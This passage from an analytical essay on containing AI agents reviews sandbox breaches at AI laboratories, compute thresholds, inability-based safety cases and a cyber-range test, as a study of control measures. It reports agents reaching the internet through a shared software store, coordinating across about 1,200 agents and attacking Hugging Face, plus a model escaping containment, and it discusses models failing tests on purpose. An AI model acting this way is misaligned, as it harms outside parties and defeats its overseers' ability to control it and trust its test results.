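A barrier is also easier to check than behaviour, as the sandbox's internet connection shows. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of model runs and found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. At that average rate, a trial of 100 runs would have had a 0.4% chance of including one. A test of whether the sandbox could reach an outside address would probably have revealed the fault before the first run, but nobody did one, and the earliest known incident dates from January. The first review also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found no further cases as serious.

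### A shared store of software

Agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a service that the company had deliberately let them use. OpenAI had switched off internet access for some training and testing. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, because many tasks need standard software. The store had its own internet link to fetch new packages.

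OpenAI wrongly assumed both that this arrangement isolated the agents from the internet and that, in most settings, it isolated them from one another. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators understood that nobody had designed the store to keep its users apart.

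Among 1,200 agents there are

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

possible pairs, and one shared service can connect them all. An engineer who checked that no agent had a direct link to another would have found nothing wrong. As with the valve on the small vessel of toxic gas, the limit on harm no longer depended on each agent's own sandbox alone.

OpenAI could have discovered this earlier. Agents had reached the internet through the store in May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity late that month. The leaders who handled a security problem with the store in early July did not understand its significance. Their staff fixed the faults they knew about by closing a route, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the store, but they kept the connection. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access.

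Detection might have done better here. At the time, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI has improved those monitors since the breach, knowing what the agents did.

### What the laboratories changed

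In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to keep sandboxes offline by default, except for a connection to the interface through which the sandbox exchanges text with the model. It also asks them to keep the keys to that interface outside the sandbox, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false.

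Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form. Although the effects were minimal, Anthropic went further in October than it had before and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In another failure at OpenAI, a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering, and the company's kill switch did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that a month later OpenAI announced that its frontier models, the most capable ones, would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model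 training environment* describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. When the company set its strongest models to attack these boundaries, they found new paths to the internet and new ways to communicate across isolated tasks. The "offline" environment therefore depends on engineers' attempts to block connections, which is weaker protection than having no connection at all.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the current arrangement, in which models train without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

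| Measure | Passive or active | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in training or internal tests | Passive | Nobody overlooking a link, such as a shared service |
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Passive | No other usable credentials within reach |
| Software that blocks all outgoing traffic by default | Passive in effect | Correct settings and no exploitable flaw |
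| A check of the isolation before testing | Active | Someone checking every route |
| A classifier that blocks attempts to escape | Active | Recognising an attempt |
| An automatic stop when a model reaches the internet | Active | Noticing the connection |
| A halt within 35 seconds of an order | Active | Someone deciding to give the order |

The software block is a borderline case between active and passive safety. It is active under the IAEA's definition because it runs on a powered computer. But a power cut that disables the block normally stops the traffic too, and the block does not depend on detecting danger.

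The 35-second halt would not qualify even for the IAEA's category D, which excludes manual starts. It is also a small part of the total delay. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, the halt would add about 1%. If 1,200 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 4,200 actions during the halt and 432,000 in the hour before it. The automatic stop is valuable mainly because it removes the wait for a human decision.

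Halting is a safe response during training, when nobody depends on the job, but it might not be safe for an agent that runs equipment. At Fukushima, a protective circuit closed the condenser valves and cut off the cooling.

### Only the access a task needs

Most useful agents need some access, so developers need a rule for deciding how much. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus gives one from computer security, the principle of least privilege, under which each program or person gets only the access the task requires.

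Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. It could give the agent full control of its bank account and monitor for suspicious payments. Or it could open a separate account, put in £2,000 each morning, and give the agent access to that account alone. If someone notices a fault after n days, the loss is at most

£2,000 × n

whatever went wrong, provided that the account has no overdraft and the agent cannot reach any other money. The company has to predict what the agent needs for its work, which is much easier than predicting how it might misbehave.

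The principle also applies to how long access lasts. Both laboratories have reduced standing access, which an account holds permanently instead of only while a task requires it. Anthropic did this for people and automated programs with access to model weights or customer data.

Least privilege limits harm only if someone understands what each permission allows. Wijk and colleagues note that the minimal permissions OpenAI's agents needed to install packages also let them leave messages in the software store. OpenAI could have prevented this by giving each agent its own store, or by copying the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand. Withholding credentials can also fail to limit harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed online.

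### What isolation costs

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements. It paused many jobs that run code, and in mid-August a significant number involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to safer environments. Monitoring also takes computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors. Cutting off an agent's connection takes none, but the agent may then be unable to look up a current document or install a program that nobody copied in advance.

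Some tests need network access, such as those that measure how a model handles real websites. Anthropic's rules allow this if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its limits, so these tests rely on active protection instead of the passive protection of isolation.

Customers need this access too, because they buy agents largely to search the web, write to people and operate other software. The new restrictions cover training and testing, so they protect outsiders from a model mainly before its release. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Offline training may make the first days after release less predictable, because developers will have seen less of the model's behavior on the live internet.

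## Where limits on AI capability differ from physical limits

A limit on the stock of a toxic gas works because an engineer can weigh the gas, the amount can't grow on its own, and chemists know what it does to people. Nobody can measure the ability to design a pathogen or break into a company's network in a comparable way. An AI system can also gain abilities after a developer has tested it, and the test may have missed some that it already had. These differences weaken all the AI limits described so far, but some much more than others.

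### Computing power in place of kilograms

Regulators who set numerical thresholds for AI models mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, and more of it usually produces a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Like the American thresholds for hazardous chemicals, this threshold gives developers extra duties but does not cap anything. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

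*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, concedes that compute is an indirect measure of risk. It still recommends compute over tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because tests cannot cover every risk that an advanced system might pose. The argument for keeping a small chemical inventory is similar, since it does not depend on foreseeing every possible accident.

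The EU's threshold weakens as methods improve, just as Aguirre's proposed cap would. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, an ability that first took C₀ operations takes

C = C₀ / gⁿ

after n years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts g between 2 and 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3 to 60. The table starts from an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The last column supposes that one chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and runs for a year.

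| Yearly gain, g | Operations needed after three years | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 7 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.5 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |

As training a given model takes fewer chips, the European Commission can lower its compute threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, but a lower threshold covers more developers and requires inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the number of advanced chips needed to train a model falls by about two-thirds a year, from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* predicts that controls on compute would no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

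The last column of the table may be too pessimistic, because better methods seem to help small training runs much less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of only about 8 times at 10¹⁵ operations. At the scale of 2023's largest models, most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress of this kind comes in jumps that nobody can plan. It also takes experiments that need compute, so *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may slow the progress that undermines the restriction.

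A threshold on training also ignores the computing that people use when they run the finished model, which is called inference. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. By such means, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which found no compute threshold that attaches duties to inference. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or adapt an existing model for less than 1% of its original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes both routes and quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

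Hooker's criticism is fair if a low compute count is supposed to show that a model is safe, but it is weaker if compute is used to decide which models deserve a closer look. Toh and Jain (2026) take roughly this second approach in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. In their scheme, high compute is enough to put a model under stricter rules, but models with low compute can also be subject to them.

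### Nothing keeps an ability fixed

No law like the conservation of mass limits what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training a model on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Toh and Jain point out that once a developer publishes a model, other people can retrain it, merge it with another model or connect it to tools, then publish the result for others to alter again. A safety test of the original does not cover these altered versions, and nobody has to test them before use.

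An AI system's capabilities can change without retraining. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on their prompts, their tools and the other systems they work with. A model that is harmless in a chat window can therefore be dangerous in a program that lets it run code for a week.

A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can control most of these additions. This is an advantage, but unlike a physical limit, the resulting limit on capability lasts only while the company protects the weights and manages the connections properly.

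### Arguing that a model cannot do harm

Developers who cannot measure an ability directly can still try to show that it is too weak to matter by writing a safety case, as nuclear and aviation engineers have long done. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into "red lines", such as being able to help make a biological weapon, and presents evidence that the system does not cross them. In 2024 developers relied mainly on arguments of this type, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024).

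Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spell out what such an argument has to establish:

1. A red team, whose job is to attack the system in order to test it, has listed ways in which users or the AI could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The team has designed test tasks that any system capable of carrying out those plans would be able to do.
3. The AI fails the tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them, and this training reliably brings out whatever ability it has.
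4. The AI will go on failing for as long as the safety case applies, even if it learns or people modify it.
5. The red team is nearly as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the AI.

This basis is much weaker than the bound on the gas vessel, because it starts from a list of plans that somebody had to think of. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to find them all. But the list is shorter than a list of everything a system might do, since one missing ability can block many plans.

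*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits that designers impose from limits that they assume the model has. Designers might deny the system an internet connection or let it run only approved tools, and an inspector can check such limits by examining the equipment and settings. They might also assume that the model does not know how to do something, which an inspector can check only indirectly.

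Lee and colleagues also count trained refusals as assumed limits, but a model that refuses to write an attack may be able to write one. Clymer and colleagues would call a safety argument based on refusals an argument from trustworthiness. They would not accept a missing internet connection as inability either, because an inability argument requires the system to be harmless even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A capable but disconnected system needs what they call a control argument, which depends on the system staying disconnected. "The system cannot do this" can therefore mean that it lacks the skill, lacks the means, or usually declines.

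Failed tests are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 26%. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and an attacker may need only one success.

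### How an inability argument expires

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then built harder ranges, spending five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for models to find.

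AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
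| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore does not show that the public versions could break into a well-guarded company. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

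*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. If a developer had filled it in for GPT-5.6 Sol, using Zero Energy as the test, the test result would have been correct, but the conclusion would have been doubtful even then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The slightly higher score on hard challenges may be chance, but it may also mean that human testers misjudge what a model finds difficult. If so, a model's failure on a task that looks easy is weak evidence that it would fail at harder ones.

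GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39% on the same three levels. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, "Elite". A developer could reasonably cite this as a remaining limit on capability, with a date after which the claim should no longer be relied on.

That date is hard to set. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, and the dangerous task is m times as long as the longest that a model can do now, the margin lasts

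d × log₂(m)

months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about seven months for d in software engineering. A dangerous task eight times too long would then come within reach in 21 months, or in 12 if d fell to four. The report's figure concerns tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and an attacker can manage with far less reliability, so the true margin is shorter. A new tool could also use it up overnight. The institute knows as much about these trends as almost anyone, and Zero Energy still fell sooner than it expected.

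A business that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that no more than a tenth linked safety claims to monitoring after release.

When an inability argument no longer holds, the developer needs another kind of argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control measures, then on trustworthiness, and finally on the advice of AI systems they have reason to believe. This shift has already begun. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025, three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon.

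OpenAI's *path to astra* describes better-trained refusals for Astra and stricter treatment of accounts that seem risky. In tests with requests designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the outcomes of ten such requests were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time, and OpenAI would depend on its other monitoring to catch it. All these measures depend on recognising a dangerous request or user. The developer has therefore moved from inherent safety to active protection just as the hazard has grown. By contrast, the Chinese pebble-bed reactor's low power density will protect its core as well in thirty years as it does now.

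### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

Critics of capability limits object that customers want the dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming skill, which is very valuable but also helps people attack computers. A company that wants to find the security holes in its own network before a criminal does needs a model that would do well on Zero Energy.

Advocates can answer that few people need every ability. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Students and the public would get small, deliberately limited models that anyone can download. Researchers and businesses would get stronger ones under registration and usage rules that tighten as capability rises. The strongest would be available only to vetted organisations, through a service that records their use. If a system's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record indicated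 different tiers, it would go into the highest of them.

This scheme limits the hazard for most users, but for the top tier it relies on identity checks and monitoring. Someone has to decide who counts as legitimate, and independent researchers may be denied access. The restriction may also be brief, because in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues estimated that models with published weights were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Toh and Jain do not claim that tiers would eliminate misuse, and they think frontier weights should stay unpublished.

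Limits on what a system can access handle the dual-use problem best. A model can look for flaws in a copy of a company's network while having no connection to other networks, so the company benefits from the skill and outsiders have some protection from it. Filtering the training data works in some parts of biology, where few people need the dangerous facts, but it doesn't work for hacking because hacking overlaps too much with ordinary programming.

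### A system that looks for a way round

Heat and gravity have no plans, but a capable agent can search for weaknesses in whatever confines it. Suppose a barrier has 1,000 possible ways through, and each has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of being open by mistake. An accident that strikes one of them at random gets through 0.1% of the time. An agent that tries them all gets through with a probability of

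1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

Gas under pressure pushes on every joint of a pipe at once, much as an AI system may probe every part of the limits placed on it. But an AI system could also combine several small flaws into a large one, or ask an engineer to lift a restriction, which gas cannot do.

Zero Energy's builders followed good defensive practice and specialists reviewed the network, but the models still found ways in that nobody had planned. The models tested their own guesses about how the network behaved, and they made or fixed the tools they needed. According to the institute, no earlier model had worked this way on its ranges. The network's defences were meant to keep intruders out, but engineers use many of the same kinds of software to keep a model inside a sandbox.

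One way to limit an AI agent is to remove the routes it could exploit. If its computer has no outside connection, the agent cannot find a way out through the network. Another is to protect secrets with keys that are infeasible to guess. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion a second would need around 10⁵⁷ years to guess it. Reasoning cannot shorten this if the key is truly random and the encryption is sound. The agent could still find a copy of the key that somebody left in a file, so these limits depend on people being careful, but they do not weaken merely because the model gets smarter.

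Another approach is to build a system that does not search for escapes. A predictor without goals would have no reason to search for one, and a quantilizer would only rarely choose a plan that people rarely choose. If this works, the barrier has to withstand only accidents, not a determined search. But an inspector cannot verify that a system has no goals as easily as that it has no network cable, so it would be unwise to weaken the barrier on the assumption that the approach has worked.

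Developers can also use their strongest models to attack a barrier before anyone relies on it, as OpenAI now does. This helps meet the requirement that the red team be about as resourceful as the system, but it assumes that the models make a real effort and report what they find. Tests of inability also depend on real effort, because a model that recognised a test could fail on purpose. Training the model on examples of the task partly addresses this, since it may bring out a skill the model would not otherwise show. Software barriers and tested inability are therefore reliable only while the testers stay ahead of the models, and both need to be reassessed with each new model.

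### Rivals who accept no limits

Every limit causes delay, costs money or drives away customers, so a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. The result could be worse than if the careful developer had set no limits, because the market leader would then be a company with no interest in them. This generalizes Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law that would let competing companies coordinate on safety. The exemption could solve the coordination problem if all the important companies joined. They might also use it to protect their position against newcomers, so a government would have to monitor their agreements.

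The alternative is a law that binds everyone who sells in a market. The EU has gone furthest, and its power to restrict access to its market may matter more than its fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million, which it might accept if ignoring a rule earned it €1 billion. However, the AI Act mostly imposes duties to assess and reduce risk, and does not cap what a model can do. Governments have also been slow to implement it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the law will not take full effect until 2028.

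Developers outside Europe can ignore a European law if they can do without European customers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". By late November, officials in Brussels were looking at a global deal after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A monitoring body would be useful, but it would not stop anyone from building a system without limits.

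Any binding agreement would also need limits that inspectors can check. Many proposals rely on compute, despite its faults, because large groups of chips are fairly easy to find. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a foreign company had filtered its training data or given its model no goals. But compute limits are also among those that algorithmic progress weakens fastest.

Filtering training data and keeping passwords out of a sandbox are inexpensive, so a developer can adopt both without waiting for a treaty or falling far behind competitors. A cap on compute or a ban on autonomous agents, however, would stop companies from selling what their customers most want to buy. Such a limit will probably last only if it binds every company that could otherwise ignore it.
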